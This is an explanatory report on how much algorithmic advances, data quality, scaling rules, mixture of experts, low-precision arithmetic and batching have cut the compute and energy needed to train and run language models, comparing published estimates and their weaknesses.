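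Progress on other tasks was at least as fast. The compute needed to match ResNet-50, a stronger image model from 2015, fell tenfold in about four years, a halving time of 17 months. In machine translation, a transformer matched a three-year-old system with 61 times less compute, a halving time of six months. Hernandez and Brown chose tasks that had attracted heavy investment and clearly improved, so these rates probably do not apply to AI tasks in general.

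The method also omits progress made before a model first reaches the chosen level. Nobody knows how much compute the methods of 2010 would have needed to match AlexNet, because nobody trained such a system. Hernandez and Brown think this omitted progress is larger than the gains they measured, and that the 44-fold figure may therefore seriously underestimate progress in image recognition.

### The answer depends on the level chosen

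A later study of image recognition showed how much the choice of level matters. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated the halving time for several levels of accuracy on ImageNet, this time counting only the model's single best guess:

| Accuracy to match | Time for the compute needed to halve |
|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 7.7 months |
| 70 per cent | 7.5 months |
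| 80 per cent | 6.7 months |
| 84 per cent | 5.4 months |
| 88 per cent | 0.7 months |

If the rate in the last row continued for a year, the compute needed would fall about 250,000-fold. The rate depends on how hard the level is to reach. Newer methods save relatively little at an easy level, because old methods can reach it with a moderate increase in compute. At a level close to the current record, an old method might need an almost unlimited amount, so nearly any recent model looks like an enormous improvement.

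Erdil and Besiroglu fitted one statistical model to more than a hundred image classifiers, so they did not have to choose a single level of accuracy. The model relates accuracy to compute, data and year of publication, and they attributed any improvement that compute and data do not explain to better algorithms. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved every 9 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

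The choice of level only partly explains why this is so much faster than 16 months. Even at 60 per cent accuracy, slightly below AlexNet's level, Erdil and Besiroglu's data give a halving time of under eight months. They used each research team's original published results, whereas Hernandez and Brown retrained the old model with modern software, which probably made it look better than it did in 2012.

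### Language models: a halving every eight months

The most widely cited estimate for language models uses a similar statistical approach. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected published results for models tested on Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They had enough information on about 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by loss, or how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

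They started from a scaling law, a formula that other researchers had fitted to the results of many training runs:

**Loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β**

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training data, and the other letters are constants. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. The other two terms shrink as the model and the data grow.

Ho and colleagues also assumed that better methods increase the effective number of parameters and training tokens, each by its own constant percentage every year. A model from 2023 then performs like an older model with more parameters and more data. They estimated the two percentages by fitting the formula to the 231 models. Training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, so savings in parameters and in data multiply. If, for example, the data needed halved every 12 months and the parameters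 needed halved every 28 months, the compute needed would halve every 8.4 months.

The team's central estimate is 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. As a check, they tried about 90 versions of the formula. The ten that best predicted results not used in the fitting had a median of 7.8 months and a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study's rate of two- to sixfold a year, which matches the 4.5-to-14.3-month interval.

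Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000-fold, which Ho and colleagues call a naive extrapolation. Their data contain no direct comparison showing even a 10,000-fold gain, because early researchers never trained language models with enough compute to match recent ones. They also warn that the figure does not mean anyone can now train a tiny model to match a huge older one.

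The compute that developers used grew even faster than algorithmic efficiency, by about a millionfold over the same nine years. Together, the two trends were equivalent to using 22 billion times as much compute at 2014 levels of efficiency. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms account for only 5 to 40 per cent of the improvement in performance and greater compute for the rest. So developers mostly used the savings to train better models rather than equally good ones with less compute.

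### A direct check: GPT-2 for $73

A simpler test, which needs no fitted formula, is the cost of matching one particular model. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical blog post from February 2026 whose author claims no expertise in the subject, compares GPT-2 with nanochat, a recent program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 for about $43,000. Nanochat matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after three hours of training that cost $73.

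That is a 600-fold drop in cost over seven years. The blogger estimates that cheaper hardware contributed about sixfold, because operations per dollar have risen by about 30 per cent a year. The remaining factor of about 100 comes from software and training data, which implies that they halved the cost about every 13 months. Some of that came from using the chips more fully, so the number of operations probably fell by less than 100-fold.

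This comparison covers one pair of models, and rental prices are only a rough guide to compute. Still, it shows slower progress than the eight-month estimate, but within that estimate's confidence interval. Unlike the 22,000-fold figure, it comes from a training run that people can repeat.

### Newer estimates run from threefold to 60-fold a year

Within a year or two of a benchmark's publication, the best models often score close to 100 per cent, and the benchmark can no longer show progress. To get round this, researchers at Epoch AI, which collects data on AI models, worked with Google DeepMind to combine many benchmarks into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to estimate a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. A model's expected score on a benchmark is 50 per cent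 when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases.

They then used Llama, a series of language models from Meta, to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. Each generation of Llama includes models of several sizes that Meta trained in the same way, so differences in capability within a generation should come from compute alone. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Among the most capable models, the part of capability that compute did not explain rose by 0.297 units a year. Compute alone would have to grow by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, to produce the same rise, so the compute needed for a fixed capability falls about sixfold a year.

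The result depends heavily on which Llama generation the team uses to estimate how capability rises with compute. The first generation gives fivefold a year, Llama 2 gives fourfold and Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. Extra compute seems to add less capability in Llama 3.1, so the team attributes more of the progress to methods. They could not explain the difference between generations. Their overall range is 1- to 50-fold a year. When they followed the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

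Another estimate uses the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and found that, with methods held fixed, time horizons grow roughly with the 0.45th power of training compute. Doubling the horizon without better methods therefore takes between four and five times as much compute.

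Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months. To produce that growth alone, compute would have had to grow about 14-fold a year. It grew roughly fourfold, which leaves a factor of about 3.5 a year for better methods. This estimate has a 95 per cent interval of 2 to 37-fold and assumes that two families of models represent all the others. METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling faster, about every 3.6 months, so the same calculation would give a higher figure today unless growth in compute sped up as well.

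The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. The paper applies Hernandez and Brown's method to models from 2023 to 2025. Its author took capability scores from an index that averages ten benchmarks, and training compute from Epoch AI's estimates. For each of about a dozen capability levels, the author found the models that set successive records for the least compute, and drew a line through them.

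The slopes of those lines ranged from about twofold a year at one level to 30,000-fold at another. The average, weighted by the author's judgement, was 57-fold a year, and the median was 16-fold. A commenter on the full post objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute for their ability, made later models look too efficient. When the author left them out, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the commenter accepted that the result did not depend on those two models. After considering other evidence, the author expects about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

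Anson Ho, who worked on both the 2024 study and the combined benchmark scale, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* in February 2026. His best guess is that the compute needed to train a model to a given level falls about tenfold a year, including tuning after the main training run, with an 80 per cent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

| Source | What it tracks | Fall in compute needed per year | Halving time |
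|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image models matching AlexNet | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image models of all levels | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Predicting the next token | 2.7-fold | 8.4 months |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Length of tasks completed | 3.5-fold | 6.6 months |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) | 38 benchmarks combined | 6-fold | 4.6 months |
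| Epoch AI (2026) | Overall judgement | 10-fold | 3.6 months |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing models | 16-fold to 57-fold | 2 to 3 months |

### Catching up is easier than going first

MIRI's figure measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level falls after one developer has reached it. The statistical studies mainly measure progress at the frontier, which is how much more compute the newest models would have needed with older methods. Nobody trains the newest models with older methods, so researchers have to estimate that compute from scaling laws.

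Catching up is probably faster, because later developers know that the level is reachable and may know how the leader got there. They can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT that kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities and needed about 3 per cent of the compute used to train it.

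Compute figures for distilled models usually leave out the training of the larger model. If that model already exists and many people use it, its training adds little compute per copy. If a company trains a large model only to distil it, the total compute is higher than without distillation. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate for this reason, but distillation is a legitimate part of the answer to MIRI's question.

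### Training does not end with the main run

After the main training run, called pre-training, developers tune the model to follow instructions, solve problems and use tools, in a stage called post-training. The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues covers only pre-training. The later estimates include some post-training gains because they use the scores of finished models, but they often lack figures for post-training compute.

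According to Epoch AI's review, a single post-training technique usually improves a model as much as training it with 5 to 30 times the compute would. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, appeared in late 2024. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a 2025 analysis that found them as big an advance as the transformer on some benchmarks. The review gives only one yearly rate for post-training gains, an informal and unexplained estimate of threefold from Anthropic.

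Training compute is also a less reliable guide to total compute for reasoning models. They write many more tokens per answer, so part of the compute that a developer saves in training is then used for inference. A reader of the MIRI post raised this objection. A model that takes a tenth of the compute to train but writes ten times as many tokens per answer may use more energy over its lifetime.

### Few companies publish their compute

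Every estimate relies on the training compute of many models, which the leading companies rarely disclose. Researchers work it out from the number of chips, the length of the training run or the size of the model, when they know any of these. Some of the most important models are missing from the data. OpenAI's o1, for example, reached Grok 3's level earlier and may have used less compute, but MIRI's data set has no reliable figure for its compute. Including o1 might have made the fall in compute at that level look slower.

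With so few points, a single pair of models can produce an absurd result. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and scored similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models implies that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5 every month, or 244 million-fold in a year. Epoch AI discards such cases and relies on the median, although Ho admits that these cases reduce his trust in the method.

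Benchmarks can also make the saving in compute look larger than it is. Developers increasingly tune models for well-known tests, and test questions sometimes end up in the training data, so a newer model can match an older model's score without being as useful.

### Did the statistics confuse better methods with bigger budgets?

The most serious criticism of the 2024 estimate concerns its assumption that every company has equally good methods in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that the quality of methods differs between companies and probably influences how much data each one uses. A company with excellent methods might lead the field with a modest data set, while a weaker rival needs a huge one. A researcher who cannot see the difference in methods would conclude that more data helps very little. The formula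 would then attribute too much of the models' improvement to the passing of time, which it uses to represent better algorithms.

The formula can also underestimate progress in algorithms. If the companies with the most data also have the best methods, it attributes to the data gains that came from the methods. Whitfill simulated both kinds of bias with a true rate of progress of 45 per cent a year. The formula gave 16.5 per cent when companies with more data had better methods, and 93 per cent when they had worse ones.

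One piece of evidence suggests that the 2024 figure is too high. The scaling-law exponent β measures how quickly loss falls as data grow. Controlled experiments that keep the method fixed give a β of about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' data gave about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to β, so the rate may be about nine times too high.

That correction applies to the yearly rate of growth, so it reduces the total gain by far more than a factor of nine. If progress were nine times slower, the compute needed would halve every six years or more instead of every 8.4 months, and the gain from 2014 to 2023 would shrink from 22,000-fold to about threefold. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first-pass estimate, because the two values of β could differ for other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the sizes of the models in their data.

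Ho calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his paper. But a threefold gain in nine years is hard to reconcile with direct comparisons. Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold gain in translation over three years, and software and data together seem to have cut the cost of matching GPT-2's performance about 100-fold in seven years. A smaller correction is plausible and would bring the statistical estimate closer to the slower rates found in direct comparisons of the same level of performance.

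### Algorithms and chips on the same scale

If AI processors keep improving at the rate that Spencer and Singh estimate, the energy for a fixed number of operations falls by a factor of about 1.35 a year. The compute needed to train a model to a fixed level falls by a factor of about 2.8 a year if it halves every eight months. Over five years, better methods and data would then give a 180-fold saving, compared with 4.5-fold from better chips. Hernandez and Brown measured a halving every 16 months in image recognition, or a factor of 1.7 a year, which is still faster than the improvement in chips. Only the lowest estimates for language models, such as Whitfill's ninefold correction, are slower.

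## Which changes to models and training made the savings?

The compute needed to train a language model to a given level fell between 2017 and 2023, probably mostly because developers replaced an older kind of network with the transformer and began to train smaller models on more text. Most other refinements each saved less than half of the compute, and their savings overlapped. Better training data has also saved a lot, perhaps more than changes in model design since 2019.

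Statistical estimates of yearly progress do not show which methods were responsible. To find out, Gundlach and colleagues, mostly at MIT, trained small language models with and without particular improvements and measured how much compute each improvement saved.

### Undoing one improvement at a time

In an ablation experiment, researchers undo one improvement in a working system to see how much worse the system gets. Gundlach and colleagues used a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They swapped one component at a time for an alternative, retuned the size of the training steps for each version, and compared the compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

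| Improvement | What it does | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier normalisation | Rescales the numbers before each step in a layer, not after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser | Gives each parameter its own step size during training | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Marks the order of the tokens by rotating the numbers that represent them | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation | Lets some numbers in a layer scale others up or down | 1.17 |
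| RMSNorm | Simplifies the rescaling | 1.09 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Shrinks the training steps as the run goes on | under 1.05 |

Combining the changes also saves less compute than multiplying their separate gains would predict. Gundlach and colleagues built a transformer to roughly the 2017 recipe, with older versions of the normalisation, position encoding, activation and schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern version would need 3.55 times less compute, but it needed only 1.33 times less. When they compared the modern transformer with the type of network that preceded it, the predicted gain was 21.7-fold and the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

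The team explains the gap by comparing AI to cars. A Ford Model T engine might run far worse in a modern car than in a Model T, because the other parts do not suit it. Someone who tested engines this way would exaggerate how much of the progress in cars came from engines. It is easy to make the same error with published claims about AI. If a developer adopts five techniques that each save 30 per cent of the compute when used alone, multiplying their effects gives a total saving of 83 per cent, but the real saving will probably be smaller.

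### Why transformers overtook LSTMs

Before 2017 the standard network for language was the long short-term memory network (LSTM). An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and updates a running summary of fixed size after each token, so it cannot start on a token until it has finished the one before. A transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, because its attention step uses the earlier tokens directly.

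Working in parallel keeps more of the chip busy and shortens the run, which saves some of the energy that chips and servers draw regardless of load. Gundlach and colleagues compared numbers of operations, which parallel work does not reduce, so their figures leave this benefit out.

Transformers also need fewer operations, and their advantage grows with the size of the training run. The team trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million, then fitted the same formula to each group:

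**Loss = 1.9 + A ÷ C^α**

C is the compute, A is a constant, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The exponent α was 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. Ten times as much compute removes 19 per cent of the avoidable loss in a transformer and 14 per cent in an LSTM. Halving the avoidable loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute for a transformer and about 31,000 times as much for an LSTM.

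In the experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Extrapolating both trends to the compute that leading models used in 2017 gives a gap of about 77-fold. Google gives a similar estimate in *How much energy does Google's AI use?* (Vahdat and Dean, 2025), which credits the transformer with a 10- to 100-fold gain in efficiency over earlier designs.

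The 2017-style transformer had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one, so the refinements since 2017 save roughly the same fraction of compute in runs of any size.

### Smaller models, more text

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing a compute budget between the size of a model and the amount of text used to train it. Under this rule, developers with ten times as much compute should train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. The rule was wrong, and later researchers traced the error partly to the small models in Kaplan's experiments and to parameters the team had not counted.

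Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that, as training computation increases, model size and the amount of training text should grow at nearly the same rate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a version of this rule in which ten times the computation calls for a model about 2.8 times as large and about 3.5 times as much text.

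Hoffmann and colleagues tested the idea against Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Training Gopher on 300 billion tokens took about 5.0 × 10^23 operations, at 6 operations per parameter per token. They trained a new model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took a similar number of operations, about 5.9 × 10^23. According to *EfficientLLM* (2025), Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, more than 7 points above Gopher.

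The scaling law for loss explains the result, because extra parameters and extra text both bring diminishing returns. Gopher had so many parameters that removing three-quarters of them adds only 0.03 to the predicted loss, while the extra text lowers it by 0.09. By the same formula, a well-balanced model could match Gopher's loss with about a quarter of its compute.

This saving also depends on the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the gain from switching from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's. The gain is about 1.2-fold for a run of 10^20 operations and 3.7-fold for one of 1.3 × 10^22, roughly the size of a leading run in 2023 on the trend they use.

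Many developers no longer aim for the balance of model size and training data that minimises training compute. Chinchilla used 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that developers now go far beyond that ratio, using more compute to train a small model so that each later request needs less. Comparing only training compute makes such a model look wasteful, even if its lifetime energy use is lower.

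### Adding up the gains

Gundlach and colleagues combined their measurements with published estimates to reconstruct progress up to 2023. Because the gains multiply, the fairest way to compare them is by how many times each one halves the compute:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Number of halvings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold | 8.5 |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | 1.9 |
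| All other changes studied | 2.6-fold | 1.4 |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 11.7 |

The switch to transformers and the Chinchilla rebalancing together account for 88 per cent of the halvings. The total gain is about 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain Ho and colleagues calculated from their statistical trend. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and many small innovations could explain the difference, but so could an error in the exponents.

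The estimated gain depends heavily on the exponents because it extrapolates from small experiments. The team ran them on eight GPUs over three days, and the largest LSTM run used less than 10^17 operations. Epoch AI objects that the 2023 figures extrapolate from these results by about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues tested how sensitive the estimate is by widening and narrowing the gap between the exponents by 25 per cent, while keeping the fitted lines close to the measured results. The total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, and the two main changes accounted for most of it in every case.

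The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale up transformers, whereas Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. Better LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

### Mixture of experts

In a conventional, or "dense", transformer, every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model splits one step of each layer into many smaller blocks, called experts. A component called a router scores the experts for each token, sends the token to the few with the highest scores, and combines their results.

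DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion, or about one-eighteenth, for each token. According to *Assembly of Experts* (2025), its router picks 8 of 256 experts. The share of active parameters is larger than one thirty-second because every token also passes through the attention step and other shared parts. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). At 6 operations per active parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. A dense model of the same size would have needed about 6 × 10^25 for the same text.

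The dense model would almost certainly be better than DeepSeek-V3, so this 18-fold difference overstates the compute-equivalent gain. The gain depends on how large a dense model must be to match DeepSeek-V3, and nobody has published that comparison.

In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two models on the same trillion tokens. One was a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active for each token, and the other was a dense model with 6.1 billion. The mixture-of-experts model scored 45.5 on average across a wide range of tests and the dense model 44.0, but the dense model needed more than seven times as much compute. The mixture-of-experts model had about 20 times as many total parameters as active ones, so the factor saved in compute was roughly a third of that ratio.

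The gain is smaller than the ratio because a parameter does nothing for the tokens that skip it. Training also adjusts each expert using only the tokens that the router sends to it, which are far fewer than the same parameters would be trained on in a dense model. In this experiment, a model with 17.5 billion parameters matched a dense model with about 6.1 billion, or 35 per cent as many. If the same percentage applied to DeepSeek-V3, it would match a dense model with about 235 billion parameters, and the gain would be about sixfold.

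Published figures for mixture of experts therefore depend on what people compare. Vahdat and Dean write that the design reduces computation and data transfer "by a factor of 10-100x". They describe a query activating a small part of a large model, so they seem to be comparing that part with the whole model. DeepSeek-V3's ratio of 18 falls in that range. For models of equal performance, Gundlach and colleagues use a gain of about twofold, based on earlier studies.

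A twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models may be too low an estimate for current models. Tian and colleagues trained more than 300 models and found that the gain grows as the compute budget rises and as the share of active experts falls. An influential 2022 study had found that the advantage faded in larger models. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the study's use of a fixed amount of training text for all models, since mixture-of-experts models need more text than dense ones to reach their best performance. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites estimates of 7-fold and 20-fold gains from two sets of experiments.

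Tian and colleagues count only operations, and mixture of experts saves less on other parts of energy use. All 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek-V3 have to be stored in the memory of many chips, and tokens have to travel to the chips that hold their experts. In DeepSeek's cluster, communication initially took about as long as computation. Its engineers ran the two at the same time, which removed the delay but not the energy needed to move the data. They also had to stop the router from sending too many tokens to a few experts, which would overload some chips and leave others idle. After each training step, the software slightly lowers the scores of overloaded experts and raises those of underused ones.

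### Training with fewer bits

Low-precision training saves energy on each operation without changing the number of operations. DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. In theory this doubles the speed of those multiplications, and it reduces the memory needed for training.

An 8-bit format covers a narrow range of values, so the software scales a set of numbers until the largest fits. A single extreme value can then push the ordinary ones close to zero. DeepSeek's engineers scaled the numbers in small groups, such as 128 at a time, so an extreme value affects only its own group.

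A second problem was that Nvidia's H800 chip kept only about 14 bits of the running total when it added up many 8-bit products, which caused errors of almost 2 per cent in one test. The engineers moved the total to 32-bit circuits after every 128 products. They also kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including the attention calculations and the router, at higher precision.

DeepSeek checked the method on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens. Their loss stayed within 0.25 per cent of the loss with 16-bit training, which is about the difference expected by chance between training runs. The company reported that V3's whole training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. That figure leaves out earlier research and test runs.

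Compute-equivalent gain does not capture savings of this kind because the operation count stays the same. It also leaves out the savings from FlashAttention, which rearranges how the attention step reads memory. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the original version of FlashAttention made some training set-ups three times faster. The post argues that such savings are limited, since a chip cannot be more than fully used and a number cannot have fewer than one bit. Engineers must also redo much of the work for each new generation of chips.

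### Optimisers

An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into adjustments to its parameters. The simplest common one, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), applies one step size to all parameters. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, takes relatively larger steps for parameters whose recent adjustments have been small. Gundlach and colleagues found that SGD needed 1.67 times as much compute as AdamW, and that AdamW's advantage did not grow with scale.

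Muon, an optimiser that the researcher Keller Jordan introduced in 2024, adjusts each table of parameters as a whole. Adjustments to a table tend to concentrate on a few dominant patterns, and Muon evens them out so that weaker patterns also contribute to each step. The Chinese company Moonshot reported in 2025 that Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW to reach the same loss.

A twofold gain would be larger than any single refinement in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations. But comparisons of optimisers depend heavily on tuning, and a new optimiser can look better than it is if its developers tune it more carefully than the old one. Researchers long considered SGD unsuitable for transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that closed most of the gap with AdamW.

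### How much comes from better data?

Every token in a training run takes the same number of operations, whether it comes from a textbook or a page of spam. If developers drop text that teaches the model little, they can reach the same performance with fewer tokens and proportionally less compute.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate this effect from changes in model design. They took a published training recipe and a public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of the two. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from 2025. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on far more of the web and uses a trained classifier to choose the text likely to improve a model most.

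At 10^19 operations, the newest data cut the compute needed to reach a given score on ten mostly multiple-choice tests by a factor of 12, and the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. These gains overlapped, so the newest recipe and data together improved on the 2019 pair by about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year, rather than the 44-fold found by multiplying the two gains.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reaches a similar conclusion using a rougher method. It splits the 100-fold reduction that software and data made in the cost of matching GPT-2 into a factor of 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from better use of the hardware, and 8 from better data. These figures are informed guesses.

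Epoch AI also suggests that data may explain most of the progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain every year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient. The differences between the two designs seem too small to explain a gain that large. Epoch AI draws on *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, a post by the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often AI-written text aimed at the tasks they care about. Developers also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2025. Still, Epoch AI is not sure this explanation fits the numbers, because some studies that try to exclude models trained on the output of larger ones also find very fast progress.

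These findings conflict with Gundlach and colleagues' less than they seem to. Patel and Han's experiment starts in 2019, after the switch to transformers, so it could not detect the largest gain in Gundlach and colleagues' table. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data because a model's loss depends on the text used to measure it, which makes it hard to compare across data sets. They cite a study in which most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another, but leave data out of their total because they consider the estimate too uncertain.

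The 12-fold figure may not hold for large models either. DeepSeek-V3 took about 300,000 times as much compute as Patel and Han's biggest runs. They expect clean data to matter most for small models, which have little capacity to spare. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer with a huge compute budget would have to train on the same pages many times. Forethought cites a study that found filtering harmful once the budget is large enough.

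The choice of test matters as well. Models trained on one of the collections, the Pile, did worse than those trained on OpenWebText, although the Pile includes scientific papers, program code and legal opinions. Patel and Han attribute this partly to their tests, which consist of general questions in English and draw on little of that material.

### Large training runs gain the most

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the savings depend heavily on the size of the training run. For a run of 10^16 operations, all the progress they studied may amount to only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give over ten years. For a run of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, they estimate a 3,360-fold gain.

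A hospital or university that trains a small model from scratch therefore gets only a small part of the gain that large AI companies report. If it already uses transformers, the four refinements since 2017 that Gundlach and colleagues tested together would cut its compute by only about a quarter. The Chinchilla rebalancing would save almost nothing, and mixture of experts would probably save less than at a large developer. Better data is the main exception, since it seems to help small models most. Small organisations can also avoid training from scratch by adapting a larger developer's published model.

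Gains that grow with scale also make it harder to define a yearly rate of progress. Suppose a company trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts model every year, using more compute each time but without inventing anything new. Its efficiency improves by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, because LSTMs fall further behind as training runs get larger. It does not improve relative to dense transformers, because Gundlach and colleagues assume a twofold gain over them that stays the same at every scale.

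The 63 per cent also does not represent electricity that anyone saved, because the comparison is with an LSTM training run of 10^22 operations, which nobody would have carried out. The number of operations actually used to train notable models rose about fourfold a year.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including limits on energy supply, could also slow progress in algorithms. Developers would lose the gains that appear only in larger runs, and researchers would find it harder to spot new methods whose benefits don't show in small experiments. Epoch AI takes this possibility seriously but doubts that scale explains all the progress. It says models improved considerably in the year to early 2026 although training compute grew little, which better data explains more easily than gains from scale.

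## How can software cut the energy of running a trained model?

Software can change a trained model's energy use per token more than tenfold on the same chip. Most of that range comes from batching, or answering many requests at once to keep the chip busy. Programmers who build on a model can often cut energy use several-fold further by choosing a smaller model that does the job and keeping its answers short. Using fewer bits per number, speculative decoding and lower power limits usually saves less, and each can raise energy use under some conditions.

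### Energy per token is power divided by speed

Prefill, when a model reads the prompt, keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. Decode, when it writes the answer one token at a time, leaves them mostly idle if the chip serves only a few users. One rule gives the energy in both phases:

**Energy per token = power ÷ tokens per second**

A GPU that draws 600 watts while writing 300 tokens a second uses 2 joules per token. Software lowers the energy per token if it raises speed by a larger factor than power, or lowers power by a larger factor than speed. Raising speed often works better, because a GPU draws a lot of power even when idle. Nvidia's H100 draws about 120 watts when idle, according to *Understanding Efficiency* (Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni, 2026).

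Energy per token can also mislead. Suppose prefill takes 50 joules and each token of the answer takes 1 joule. A 50-token answer uses 100 joules, or 2 per token, and a 500-token answer uses 550 joules, or 1.1 per token. The longer answer uses less energy per token but over five times as much in total. For this reason, *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) recommends measuring energy per request as well.

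Researchers have tested dozens of ways to save energy in inference. Masthan Ali, Danish and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference*, reviewed 123 such studies and found that they report effects on speed and accuracy inconsistently. Most experiments also count only the GPU's energy use. Savings from different studies are therefore hard to compare, and adding them up would be misleading.

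### Batching

In batching, a server runs several requests through the model together, so that one reading of the parameters produces a token for each user. Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *Only Accepted Tokens Count*, measured this on an H100 with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The speed and power in this table follow from the energy and time per token that they report:

| | 1 request at a time | 64 requests at a time |
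|---|---|---|
| Energy per token (joules) | 3.10 | 0.081 |
| Time each user waits per token (milliseconds) | 9.4 | 11.3 |
| Tokens per second for all users | 106 | 5,660 |
| Power (watts) | 330 | 460 |

When the chip processed 64 requests at once instead of one, it produced 53 times as many tokens per second and drew 1.4 times the power, so energy per token fell 38-fold. Each user waited 20 per cent longer for each token.

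Reading from memory accounts for much of the difference. At 16 bits each, the parameters take up about 16 gigabytes. Ma and colleagues cite about 93 picojoules for each byte read from memory on a similar chip, so reading them all once uses about 1.5 joules. That is half the energy of generating a token for a single user, but when 64 users share the reading, it comes to about 0.02 joules each.

Mixture-of-experts models slow down more than dense ones as requests are added, because each extra request uses its own experts and the chip has to read their parameters too. In the same tests, going from 1 request to 32 made each user's wait per token 2.5 to 4 times as long on mixture-of-experts models and 9 to 34 per cent longer on dense ones.

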